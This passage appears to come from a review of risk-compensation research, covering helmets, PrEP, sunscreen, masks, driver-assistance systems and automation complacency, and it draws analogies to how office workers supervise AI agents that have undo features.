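Helmets protect cyclists, so cyclists have a reason to ride differently when wearing one. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, had 35 volunteers ride 0.4 kilometers downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one and said the ride felt riskier. The others rode at the same speed either way. Fyhri and Phillips (2013), in *Emotional reactions to cycle helmet use*, told 27 cyclists to steer with one hand to make the ride feel more dangerous,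 and found the same pattern.

The Norwegian researchers saw this as a sign of compensation, in which regular users feel protected by their helmets and ride faster. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reply in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* that if people slow down when they take their helmets off, this does not show that they sped up when they first put one on. They are right, since a regular user may slow down simply because riding bareheaded feels strange, and she might return to her usual speed after a week. But the result doesn't rule out compensation either, because she may have gradually sped up over years of wearing a helmet.

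If compensation develops with use, new users should show it once they are used to a helmet. Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation theory and bicycle helmets*, tested this with 31 people who did not normally wear helmets. Each rode 2.4 kilometers downhill with and without a helmet. They then spent up to two hours getting used to the helmet on another route and repeated both rides. After the break, average speeds with and without the helmet differed by only 0.32 km/h, with a plausible range from −0.9 to 1.5. The researchers conclude that compensation is unlikely. But two hours may be too short to form a habit, and Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017), in *A longitudinal study of risk compensation from bicycle helmets*, call for studies in which people wear helmets for several weeks.

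The same difference could appear with AI agents. Office workers who have had an undo button for a year may become very cautious when they lose it, while people who have just received one may not change their behavior. An experimenter who only removes the button could therefore overestimate how much adding one makes people less careful.

### Studies of cyclists who choose their own helmets

Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behavior. They judged that 18 did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. Ten found that helmeted cyclists behaved more safely than others.

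These totals overstate the strength of the evidence. Only the three Norwegian experiments measured how the same people rode with and without a helmet. The review counts all three as not supporting risk compensation, although the first two were originally reported as consistent with it. Most of the other studies compared people who had chosen to wear helmets with people who had not, so they have the same selection problem as the insurance surveys. Igor Radun co-wrote both the review and the critique of Gamble and Walker, so the two are not independent.

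But the evidence that helmets increase risk-taking is even weaker. Both supporting studies came from Walker's laboratory, and neither showed cyclists riding more dangerously. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, published in 2007, Walker rode with and without a helmet and found that drivers passed closer when he wore one. That study measured drivers' behavior, and Walker may have ridden differently because he knew when he was wearing the helmet.

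A trial in Bordeaux shows how riders' choices about when to wear a helmet can look like risk compensation. Researchers lent bicycles to 1,798 people and randomly gave some of them free helmets. Cameras later recorded men with helmets averaging 19.2 km/h and men without them averaging 16.8 km/h, which the researchers attributed to risk compensation. However, they had randomized who received a free helmet, not who wore one on a given trip. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that a man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, then put one on for a fast ride at the weekend. The researchers also had no speed measurements from before they gave out the helmets.

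The obvious remedy would be to compare everyone offered a free helmet with everyone who was not, but men wore helmets in only 5.1% of observations. Even if wearing a helmet added 2.4 km/h, the average speed of the group offered helmets would probably have risen by only about 0.2 km/h. Despite these problems, 15 of the 20 publications that Radun and colleagues found citing the trial used it as evidence of risk compensation. Radun and Lajunen had made the same mistake in an earlier report.

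*Risk compensation?* (Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert, 2018) reports on 3,416 recorded trips by 76 German cyclists. Trips with a helmet were longer and faster, but helmets had no effect on speed after the researchers adjusted for trip length and other factors. The researchers suspect that people who expect to ride fast put on a helmet because they know the trip is riskier. Similarly, an undo feature could seem to cause risky delegation if users turned it on mainly before risky jobs.

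### What a safety label on an agent could do

A company could put a green shield and the word "Protected" beside its agent's name without changing what the agent can do or what users can undo. The office worker may then think she can recover any deleted file, and in the earlier model this kind of false belief increased her losses. The helmet experiments are not evidence against this, because Gamble and Walker did not lead anyone to believe that the helmet would protect their winnings.

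The shield could also prime her to be bolder with tasks she knows it does not cover, such as emailing a client. The evidence for this is weak. A small effect is possible, but a company has little reason to expect a large one. Cyclists who were new to helmets did not change their behavior even when the helmets actually protected them.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying whether participants see the shield and whether they read a plain statement of what undo restores. If the shield changes delegation only among people who did not read the statement, it probably works through mistaken beliefs. If it has the same effect on people who read and understood the statement, priming becomes more plausible. Software can assign the conditions and display the shield, so no experimenter needs to meet the participants or know which version they see.

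## Do people behave more riskily after being given a protective product?

Some people take more risks after being given a protective product, but the increases are mostly small, and several careful trials have found none. A trial can change how well people are protected, what they believe about their protection, or both. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from failing to distinguish these two changes.

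### Why a blinded trial hides the response

In a blinded, placebo-controlled trial, some participants get the real drug, the rest get an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient, and participants don't know which they have. This is the best way to learn whether a drug works, because both groups should behave alike. For the same reason, it can't show whether protection makes people take more risks. Suppose a participant thinks the drug would halve her risk of infection and that she has a 50% chance of having received it. She expects her risk to fall by a quarter, and so does a similar participant in the other group. If that makes them both less careful, there will be no difference between the groups to detect.

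*Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) explains this problem for PrEP, a medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The iPrEx trial gave PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) looked for risk compensation anyway by comparing participants by which pill they thought they were taking. After twelve weeks, 553 thought they were taking PrEP, 223 thought they were taking the placebo, and 1,429 said they didn't know.

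Participants who thought they had the drug and those who thought they did not both reported fewer partners and more condom use as the trial went on. Among participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom at the start, those who thought they had the drug were no more likely to report it later than those who thought they did not (risk ratio 0.9, plausible range 0.6 to 1.4).

People may underreport risky sex, so the researchers also looked at infections. Syphilis was no more common among those who thought they had the drug. Among people taking the placebo, those who wrongly thought they had the drug caught HIV at 0.8 times the rate of those who guessed correctly. This comparison is useful because the drug protected no one in either group. However, the plausible range ran from 0.4 to 1.8, so a large increase remains possible.

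This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because participants formed their own beliefs about whether they had the drug or the placebo. Those who thought they had the drug had averaged 12.8 receptive partners in the three months before they received any pills, compared with 7.7 for those who thought they had the placebo. If participants had been surveyed only during the trial, this difference could have looked like risk compensation. Marcus and colleagues suggest that people who took more risks may have told themselves they had the drug because believing it made them less anxious.

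Few participants felt well protected, either. Nobody had yet announced that the drug worked, and only a third of those who thought they were taking it rated it as highly effective. People who start PrEP today know what they are taking and that it works, so they have more reason to change their behavior.

### When people know they have the drug

McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, randomly assigned 544 men at 13 English clinics to start PrEP immediately or after a year. All of them had recently had anal sex without a condom. The trial was open-label, so participants knew whether they were getting PrEP. The table compares the groups during the first year.

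| | Immediate PrEP | Deferred PrEP |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections | 3 | 20 |
| Receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners | 21% | 12% |
| Any bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |
| Rectal gonorrhea or chlamydia | 36% | 32% |
| Average number of screenings for such infections | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The second row suggests that PrEP made some men less careful. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the groups did not differ in their total number of partners. Men in the immediate group also came to the clinic more regularly to collect their pills, so they had more screenings, and more screenings find more infections. After adjustment for the number of screenings, the odds of rectal gonorrhea or chlamydia were the same in both groups, with a plausible range from 28% lower to 38% higher. The adjustment could have hidden some risk compensation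 if men also came in more often because they were taking more risks.

PROUD's behavioral data have gaps. So few men completed the monthly questionnaires and daily diaries that the researchers instead used questionnaires from the start and end of the year, and only 406 men returned the second one. Men on PrEP may also have been more willing to report sex without condoms, since they had less reason to be embarrassed about it. Dunn and Glidden still call PROUD the most robust evidence available at the time, though Dunn had worked on PROUD and Glidden on iPrEx.

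The deferred group also had a safety net. Doctors prescribed 174 courses of post-exposure medication to 85 of its members, compared with 14 courses in the immediate group. People take this medication for four weeks after a risky encounter, and it can work only if they start within two or three days. PROUD therefore compared protection before an encounter with some protection after it, and men with neither might have been more careful than the deferred group.

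Any extra risk-taking came nowhere near canceling the benefit. HIV infections were 86% less frequent in the immediate group, and that figure already includes the effect of changed behavior. If a product cuts the risk of each exposure by 90%, its users would need ten times as many exposures to return to their original risk. But PrEP does not protect against gonorrhea, so any extra exposure raises the risk of catching it. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* describes how, as confidence in PrEP grew, concern shifted from HIV to other infections and their resistance to drugs.

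PROUD could not show whether PrEP leads men who always use condoms to stop, because it did not admit them. In a French survey described in *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. These answers are guesses about future behavior, and trials that enroll only people who already take the risk can't test them. Similarly, an experiment on undo that recruited only people who already let agents delete files could not show whether undo leads other people to start.

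Studies without a comparison group are harder to interpret. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* reports on 1,013 people in Kenya and Uganda who had a partner with HIV. The share of couples having sex without a condom fell from 65% to 32% in the month after they started PrEP. The pills probably didn't cause this drop. Risky behavior also fell in iPrEx, even among people who thought they had the placebo, perhaps because of the counseling and regular testing, or because people tend to join such studies when their risk is unusually high. The Kenya and Uganda paper also notes that studies of men who have sex with men suggest the opposite change after they start PrEP.

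### Sunscreen and the effect of not burning

In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know who has which product, but participants can still notice its effects. In *Sunscreen use and duration of sun exposure*, Autier, Doré and colleagues (1999) gave 87 French and Swiss people aged 18 to 24 a sunscreen for their summer holidays, with a sun protection factor (SPF, a measure of how well it delays sunburn) of either 10 or 30. They told participants that the study was about moles and other pigmented marks on the skin, and gave no advice about the sun.

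The SPF 30 group spent an average of 72.6 hours in the sun, 25% more than the SPF 10 group's 58.2 hours. Both groups used the same amount of sunscreen and had similar experiences of sunburn. Most of the extra time was spent sunbathing, which the SPF 30 group did for 3.1 hours per day, compared with 2.6 for the SPF 10 group. Time spent on other outdoor activities hardly differed. This fits Hedlund's condition that people need a motive to change their behavior, since sunbathers want more sun, whereas people playing volleyball are outside for the game.

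The participants were probably responding to how their skin reacted to the sun, since they couldn't have been responding to a label. Someone who stays on the beach until her shoulders start to sting will stay longer with a stronger sunscreen, even if she doesn't know how strong it is. If she comes home unburned, she may also go out earlier the next day.

A second trial supports this explanation. *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation* (Autier, Doré and colleagues, 2000) repeated the design with 58 young people who sunbathed on holiday. Both groups began sunbathing at the same hour on their first two days. After that, the SPF 30 group tended to start earlier and earlier, while the SPF 10 group started later. If the groups had differed from the outset, the gap should have appeared on the first day.

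The difference in sunbathing time was also largest among people who never burned.

| Sunburns during the holiday | Median sunbathing per day, SPF 10 | Median sunbathing per day, SPF 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 hours | 3.0 hours |
| One | 2.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Two or more | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours |

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The first row contains only 23 people. The rows also aren't randomized groups, because whether someone burned depended partly on her sunscreen and how long she stayed out. The overall difference, a median of 3.0 hours versus 2.4, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

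A blinded trial can reveal a behavioral response to sunscreen but not to PrEP, because the two give users different feedback. A sunbather learns within a day whether she has burned. Someone taking PrEP who remains uninfected after one encounter learns almost nothing about his protection, because he would probably have avoided infection anyway. O'Neill and Williams made a similar distinction between brakes and airbags.

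A larger trial did not find that people sunbathed longer with stronger sunscreen. In *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior* (2005), 367 people on one-week holidays at French seaside resorts received SPF 40 labeled "high protection", SPF 40 labeled "basic protection", or SPF 12 labeled "basic protection". The label made no difference. People with the stronger sunscreen sunbathed slightly less during the week (12.9 hours compared with 14.6), and fewer of them burned (14% compared with 24%).

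The length of the holiday may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in the 1999 trial were away for about twenty days, which gave them longer to learn how much sun their skin could tolerate. They were also all young adults. *Sunscreen abuse for intentional sun exposure*, a review, limits the effect to sun-sensitive people who stay in the sun on purpose. The seaside trial is good evidence that stronger sunscreen doesn't make holidaymakers in general stay out longer, at least within a week.

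### Changing only what people believe

The opposite experiment keeps people's protection the same and changes only what they believe about it. Chiou, Yang and Wan (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Dietary Supplementation*, gave all participants a placebo but told some of them it was a vitamin. Those who thought they had taken a vitamin expressed less desire to exercise and were more likely to choose a buffet over a healthy organic meal. In a second experiment, participants had to return a pedometer to a researcher elsewhere on campus. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, those who thought they had taken a vitamin chose a shorter walk, although the researchers had just reminded them that walking is healthy.

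The researchers call this licensing, meaning that doing something good seems to give people permission to indulge afterwards. Licensing differs from risk compensation because it doesn't require any reduction in danger. A man who eats cake after going to the gym may feel he has earned it, without thinking that the gym has made cake any healthier. But participants who thought they had taken a vitamin also felt less vulnerable to harm, and the researchers' analysis suggested that this feeling explained their choices, which is closer to risk compensation.

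The analysis can't show which explanation is right. OnlineStatBook's *Dietary Supplements and Health-Risk Behaviors* notes that the researchers measured feelings of invulnerability only after participants had taken the pill, using a scale validated only for adolescents. A better test would have some people take the vitamin themselves and tell others that their lunch already contained it. Both groups would feel equally protected, but only the first would have done something virtuous. The distinction could matter for software too, because a user who turns on backups herself may feel she has done her share of the checking, while a user whose employer turned them on has no reason to feel that way.

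The same laboratory reported a similar result in *A randomized experiment to examine unintended consequences of dietary supplement use among daily smokers* (2011). Smokers who thought they had taken a vitamin smoked more than those who knew they had taken a placebo. Because both results come from one laboratory, the second is not an independent replication. The experiments on religious reminders held up poorly when other researchers repeated them, so the vitamin results deserve caution until another laboratory reproduces them in a large preregistered study.

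### Masks and children's safety gear

People can see a mask, so it can change behavior for reasons unrelated to feeling safe. In the Paris experiments by Aranguren and colleagues, pedestrians came slightly closer to a tester who wore one. But in *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021) found that people outside shops in Berlin kept farther from a researcher standing in line if the researcher wore a mask. The experiment took place in the spring of 2020, before masks were common there, so people may have taken the mask as a request for distance or a reminder of the virus. A protective product can therefore also act as a warning, and its net effect may change as people get used to it.

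Children offer a clearer case of risk compensation. In *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior*, Morrongiello, Walpole and Lasenby (2007) had school-age children run an obstacle course with and without safety gear. The children ran faster with the gear on, and they tripped, fell and bumped into things more often. The effect was larger in children who liked thrills. Bulky gear might explain some of the stumbles, but it is unlikely to explain the faster running. Because the children could both see and feel the gear, the experiment can't separate the effect of their beliefs about it from the effect of finding that bumps hurt less.

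Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) argue in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* that fear of risk compensation does more harm than risk compensation itself, because it delays useful measures. They reviewed six mask trials that also recorded hand washing, covering more than 2,000 households. None found that masks made people wash their hands less, and in two trials the groups with masks reported washing them more.

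The skeptics' policy argument is sound, since people who compensate only a little usually still end up safer. The evidence that people don't compensate at all is weaker. None of the six trials was designed to measure risk compensation, and a person who feels safe behind a mask might stand closer to others and still wash her hands. The Paris experiments, published later, found partial compensation, which contradicts the claim that people don't compensate at all but supports the skeptics' advice.

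### Separating belief from protection

These trials suggest a four-group design in which researchers separately vary whether people have the protection and whether they are told they have it. Psychologists who study alcohol and other drugs call this a balanced placebo design. The table shows where the trials would fit, counting a weaker sunscreen as no protection.

| | Told they are protected | Not told they are protected |
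|---|---|---|
| Protected | Immediate PrEP; SPF 40 labeled "high protection" | SPF 40 labeled "basic protection" |
| Not protected | Placebo described as a vitamin | Deferred PrEP; SPF 12 labeled "basic protection"; placebo described as a placebo |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of belief, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the protection itself, including anything people learn from experience. PROUD compared opposite corners of the table, so it can't separate the two effects. The vitamin experiments used only the bottom row. Blinded trials such as iPrEx don't fit in either column, because every participant knows they might be protected.

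The bottom left group is the difficult one because researchers must tell people they have protection they lack. That is harmless with a vitamin, but the sunscreen researchers left out a group given SPF 12 labeled "high protection" for ethical reasons, so they could test the label only on people with the strong sunscreen. They could not tell whether a reassuring label would have led people with the weak sunscreen to stay out and burn, which is the case that matters most for safety.

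Researchers can fill all four groups without lying by varying the odds of protection. They could tell half the participants that they have a 90% chance of getting it and the other half that they have a 10% chance, then assign it at those rates. With 200 participants, about ten would expect protection and not have it. The risk to those ten would still have to be acceptable, and ten people are too few to learn much from, so a useful study would need many more participants.

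Even with four equal groups, testing whether the message matters more when the protection is missing takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the message of the same size. The study would also have to last long enough for participants to learn from experience, since the groups of sunbathers in the second trial by Autier and colleagues didn't start to diverge until after their second day on the beach.

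## How do drivers change their behavior when the car assists them?

Drivers pay a little less attention to the road when the car controls its own speed, and much less when it also steers. They also tend to react later when something goes wrong, although a timely warning usually prevents a crash. There is less evidence that assistance makes people drive faster or follow more closely.

Driving an assisted car resembles delegating to an AI agent because the driver hands over part of a continuous task and must still step in when the system reaches its limits. Most of these experiments show how vigilance changes after people delegate. Only one varied a safety net, which was a seat belt.

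### Speed and following distance

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) tested it in a simulator with four groups of drivers, who differed in their self-reported speed and ability to ignore distractions. With the system, drivers went faster, came closer to the vehicle ahead and braked harder. These changes were similar in all four groups.

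Peltzman's model predicts the higher speed, but the other two changes could have a different cause. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for her brakes late, so she gets closer and has to brake harder. Inattention or misplaced confidence can therefore look like bolder driving, and researchers need to measure attention separately.

In Wilde's theory, as Hoyes et al. explain, drivers can respond to a safer road by driving faster, overtaking more, leaving smaller margins or paying less attention. The theory also covers choices people make outside the drive itself. Simulator tests such as Jackson's (1991) *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* are poorly suited to studying those choices because the experimenter decides that the participant will drive. Someone whose own car assists her might set out on a long night journey she would once have avoided, much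 as an office worker with an undo function might delegate deletions to an automated agent.

### Go-karts with and without a seat belt

In *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation* (Streff and Geller, 1988), people drove a five-horsepower go-kart around an oval track in two phases of 15 trials. Some wore a seat belt in the first phase and others did not. For the second phase, half the drivers put on a belt or took theirs off, and the rest made no change.

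Streff's dissertation, *Driving safety and safety engineering*, reports no risk compensation in comparisons between drivers who wore belts and other drivers who didn't. But drivers who put on a belt for the second phase drove significantly faster than those who changed nothing and those who took their belts off.

One explanation is that people respond more to a change in protection than to its level. A driver who has just put on a belt notices that she feels more secure, while one who has worn it from the start has nothing to compare it with. The belt might also have held drivers in place on the bends, making it easier, as well as safer, to drive fast.

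Comparing different people is also less sensitive, because some people drive much faster than others with or without a belt. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, comparing the speeds of two separate groups takes about 175 people per group for 80% power. Comparing how much the groups' speeds change between the two phases takes only about 70 per group, if people's speeds in the two phases have a correlation of 0.8. An experiment that finds no difference between separate groups may therefore have been too small to detect one.

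Both within-subject and between-group designs can test risk compensation. ISHN argues that only a within-subject design can, because the theory predicts what individuals do after they become safer. But if researchers assign belts at random, comparing separate groups shows whether belted people drive faster on average, which is what matters for people who have always had belts. The within-subject comparison shows what happens when someone gains a belt.

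The Norwegian cyclists who were new to helmets did not speed up, but the go-kart result suggests that users who have just gained an undo button may respond differently from those who have always had one.

### What drivers do with the attention they save

Effects on attention are larger and better documented. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compares ordinary driving with adaptive cruise control and with highly automated driving, in which the car controls both speed and steering. The first two rows of the table show averages from 32 and 12 studies. The third comes from a simulator experiment by Carsten and colleagues with 49 drivers, 25 of whom provided the data on adaptive cruise control.

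| | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload reported by drivers, from 0 to 100% | 43.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car, relative to manual driving | 100% | 112% | 261% |
| Time spent using a DVD player | 2.6% | 4.0% | 32.5% |

The large jump comes when the car takes over the steering. A person who steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every three seconds, which leaves little time to watch a film. Once the car steers, the task no longer regularly requires her to look at the road. The DVD figures may exaggerate the difference, though, because everyone in that experiment drove manually first and used the most automated system last, when they may have been bored.

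Drivers also turned to other activities in real cars. Llaneras and colleagues observed 12 people in a highly automated car on a test track. Ten reached into a rear compartment, eight ate, and six texted or emailed. Only one or two of 12 did each of these things with adaptive cruise control, but those drives were about half as long, which gave people less opportunity. In another test, Omae and colleagues warned 30 people that the automated steering might fail and that they would have to intervene, but eight still fell asleep.

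Automation can make drivers more aware of the road if they use the attention it frees to watch it. When researchers asked 12 drivers in a military convoy to look out for barrels, cones and other targets, the drivers spotted 47% of them with automation and 39% without it. But in a simulator experiment that gave drivers other visual tasks, such as reading a map, they noticed 63% of sheep and police cars at the roadside with automation and 77% without it. De Winter and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on what drivers are motivated or instructed to do.

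### Reacting when something goes wrong

Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) measured the benefit and the drawback of this freed attention. On a test track, 18 experienced drivers followed another car while searching for items on a display. Each drove, in varied order, without adaptive cruise control and with two versions of it, one that kept a short distance and one that kept a long one. With the system, drivers found about 4.4 items per minute instead of 3.9, but took 2.7 seconds instead of 2.0 to react to the brake lights ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 meters in the extra 0.7 seconds. The effect was strongest in people who scored high on sensation seeking.

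The same pattern appears with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded later to hazards such as pedestrians, and came closer to hitting them, when the car was driving. When they drove manually, most acted before the hazard became urgent.

The effect of the delay depends on how much time the driver has. In a small simulator study reviewed by de Winter and colleagues, automated steering failed two seconds before a bend, an alarm sounded only at the moment of failure, and all five drivers left the road. In another, inattentive drivers avoided a stationary object when warned five or seven seconds before they would have reached it. Those with five seconds checked their mirrors less and were more likely to brake than steer around it.

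Some results don't fit the general pattern. In an experiment with 43 drivers, 58% of those driving manually ran a red light, compared with 13% of those using adaptive cruise control and 30% of those in a highly automated car. In another simulator, drivers took over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it alone when it was likely to cope. Such sensible supervision requires drivers to know what the system can do.

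### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments on this kind of knowledge. Each of the 106 participants, all Volvo employees, supervised a car that followed another vehicle almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about three seconds away.

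In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but gave them no reminders, and it braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away too much, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on the car's limits. The other 60 had attended a training session explaining that the car would not detect objects on the road. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road most of the time, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Most of them expected the car to act or realized too late that it would not.

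Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not noticeably reduce crashes. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it. These groups are too small to rule out a useful benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from 16 fewer crashes per hundred drivers to 29 more. But Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that the rule did not make drivers respond earlier either.

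Attention still mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues report that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Someone who looks at the road less has fewer chances to learn how the car behaves. But researchers could not tell from gaze alone who would act, because a driver can see a garbage bag clearly and expect the car to steer around it. In the same way, an office worker may read in an agent's log that it has deleted a contract and assume the deletion was justified. An experimenter who records only how long the worker looks at the log would count her as vigilant.

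Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car. They gave these ratings after the event, though, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing. The experiments also had no group that drove manually, so they can't show how many of the crashes automation caused.

The drivers also had a safety net that the researchers did not vary. A backup safety driver rode in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Some drivers who crashed said that this was a controlled test and hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous. Comparing drivers who knew about these protections with drivers who did not would have tested risk compensation directly, but it would have raised ethical difficulties.

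### From a one-hour session to months on the road

The experiments that de Winter and colleagues combined lasted an average of one hour, including training, and none lasted more than three hours. People can change a lot even in that time. In one simulator experiment, only 16 of 44 drivers responded when the automation first failed to brake, but 36 did so the second time. But learning about one failure may not prepare people for another. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag, and 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the bag.

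Field trials last longer, but their results conflict. A European trial, using video of 416 events, found that drivers were about three times as likely to be doing something besides driving when using adaptive cruise control. In an American trial with 66 drivers, other activities took up 19% of the time with or without it. The trials counted different activities. Drivers could also choose when to switch the system on, perhaps mainly on quiet roads where they would feel free to eat or talk anyway.

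Experience may improve drivers' understanding of the system. A survey in the review found that the longer people had owned adaptive cruise control, the more they knew about its limits. But people who misunderstood it may have stopped using it, or never have learned what they had misunderstood. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared regular users with non-users and found harmful adaptation when the system failed. Drivers' reactions depended on their understanding of the system but not on their trust in it.

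This seems to contradict the Volvo experiments, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Pipkorn and colleagues had drivers rate how much they trusted the car to handle that particular obstacle. These ratings partly reflect what drivers believe the car can do, and a driver can trust a system in general while knowing that it doesn't detect garbage bags.

Car makers try to keep drivers attentive with monitoring systems, but drivers can satisfy some of these without paying much attention. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user describes forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and made them take over. Another found it hard to prove their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off. A nudge shows that someone is touching the wheel, but the Volvo experiments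 show that this guarantees little.

An article on the traffic safety website Science Serving Society distinguishes driver performance (what people can do) from driver behavior (what they actually do), and argues that simulators and test tracks can measure only performance. That is too strict, since participants who watched films or fell asleep were showing behavior that nobody had asked for. But a simulator removes the danger that may keep people alert on a real road, and an experimenter in the passenger seat may discourage them from picking up a phone. A short session is therefore better at showing that automation frees people's attention than at predicting how they will use that attention after six months.

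### What carries over to AI agents

People supervising an agent probably also turn to other work once it no longer needs their regular input. An agent that needs the office worker to choose a folder every minute resembles adaptive cruise control, while one that runs alone for an hour resembles highly automated driving. If the comparison holds, her attention will drop most sharply when the last regular input disappears, rather than falling steadily as the agent improves. After only half an hour of good performance, she may also expect the agent to handle cases listed in its instructions as beyond its abilities. How the agent's reliability affects this is a separate question that researchers have studied mostly in other kinds of automation.

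A driver who stops watching risks her life, while the office worker risks some files and perhaps an awkward conversation with her manager. The office worker has less reason to stay alert, so agents could reduce vigilance more than cars do. But she usually has more time to respond. Drivers who had not been paying attention could still avoid a stationary object with only five to seven seconds' warning, and undo can give the office worker days to correct a mistake.

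But those drivers had an alarm to warn them. Even without one, a driver can feel the car slow down or see it drift toward the next lane. An agent that deletes the wrong contract may give no such signal, so the office worker may not notice the mistake while she can still undo it.

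## Does more reliable automation make people worse at noticing its failures?

People usually catch a smaller share of an automated system's failures when its reliability is high and steady, especially if they have other work to do at the same time. It can make sense to watch a reliable system less, and people also overlook rare things even when they are looking for them, so a low detection rate doesn't always mean carelessness.

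### A simulated flight with one automated task

In the classic laboratory set-up, a participant flies a simple computer simulation. She uses a joystick to keep a marker on a target and moves fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system corrects most faults on the engine gauges. It occasionally misses one, and she has to notice the fault and respond. The automation's reliability is the share of faults it corrects.

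Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied over time. When people also had manual tasks to do, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well with either kind, so the problem was that the manual tasks competed for their attention.

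That comparison concerned how steady the automation was. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues varied how reliable it was. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the whole job by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later trained 120 non-pilots for either 30 or 60 minutes and compared three kinds of reliability. High, constant reliability increased complacency, which they defined as the inability to detect a malfunction. By that definition, anyone who misses a failure is complacent, even if she divided her attention sensibly.

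*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies of systems that fail very rarely. People who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less effectively. Trust may have made them look less, but people who looked less would also have seen fewer failures and so had less reason for distrust. Bailey concluded in an earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's monitoring of highly reliable systems.

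In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined earlier experiments and found that more extensive automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. These experiments found the largest lapses when people were doing another task at the same time, like an office worker who answers email while her agent sorts files.

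### Missed faults and false alarms

Many automated systems warn people when something looks wrong. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on such a system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds and reliance means relaxing when it is silent, and a person can do one without the other.

Suppose an agent moves 10,000 files and puts 100 of them in the wrong place. A program then checks the files and flags 95% of the misplaced ones and 5% of the others. The office worker gets 590 warnings, of which 495 are false, so only 16% point to a real error. Among the 9,410 files without a warning, just five are misplaced. She would be right to rely on the absence of a warning, but she may soon start dismissing the warnings she does get.

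False alarms mainly reduce a user's compliance, while missed errors mainly reduce her reliance. She notices a false alarm when she opens the file and finds nothing wrong, but a missed error doesn't affect her trust until she discovers it, which may take months. A program can therefore lose her trust through false alarms that each waste a few seconds, yet keep it after missing an error that loses her a contract. A confirmation gate that appears before every action works like an alarm that is almost always false.

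### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for knives in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

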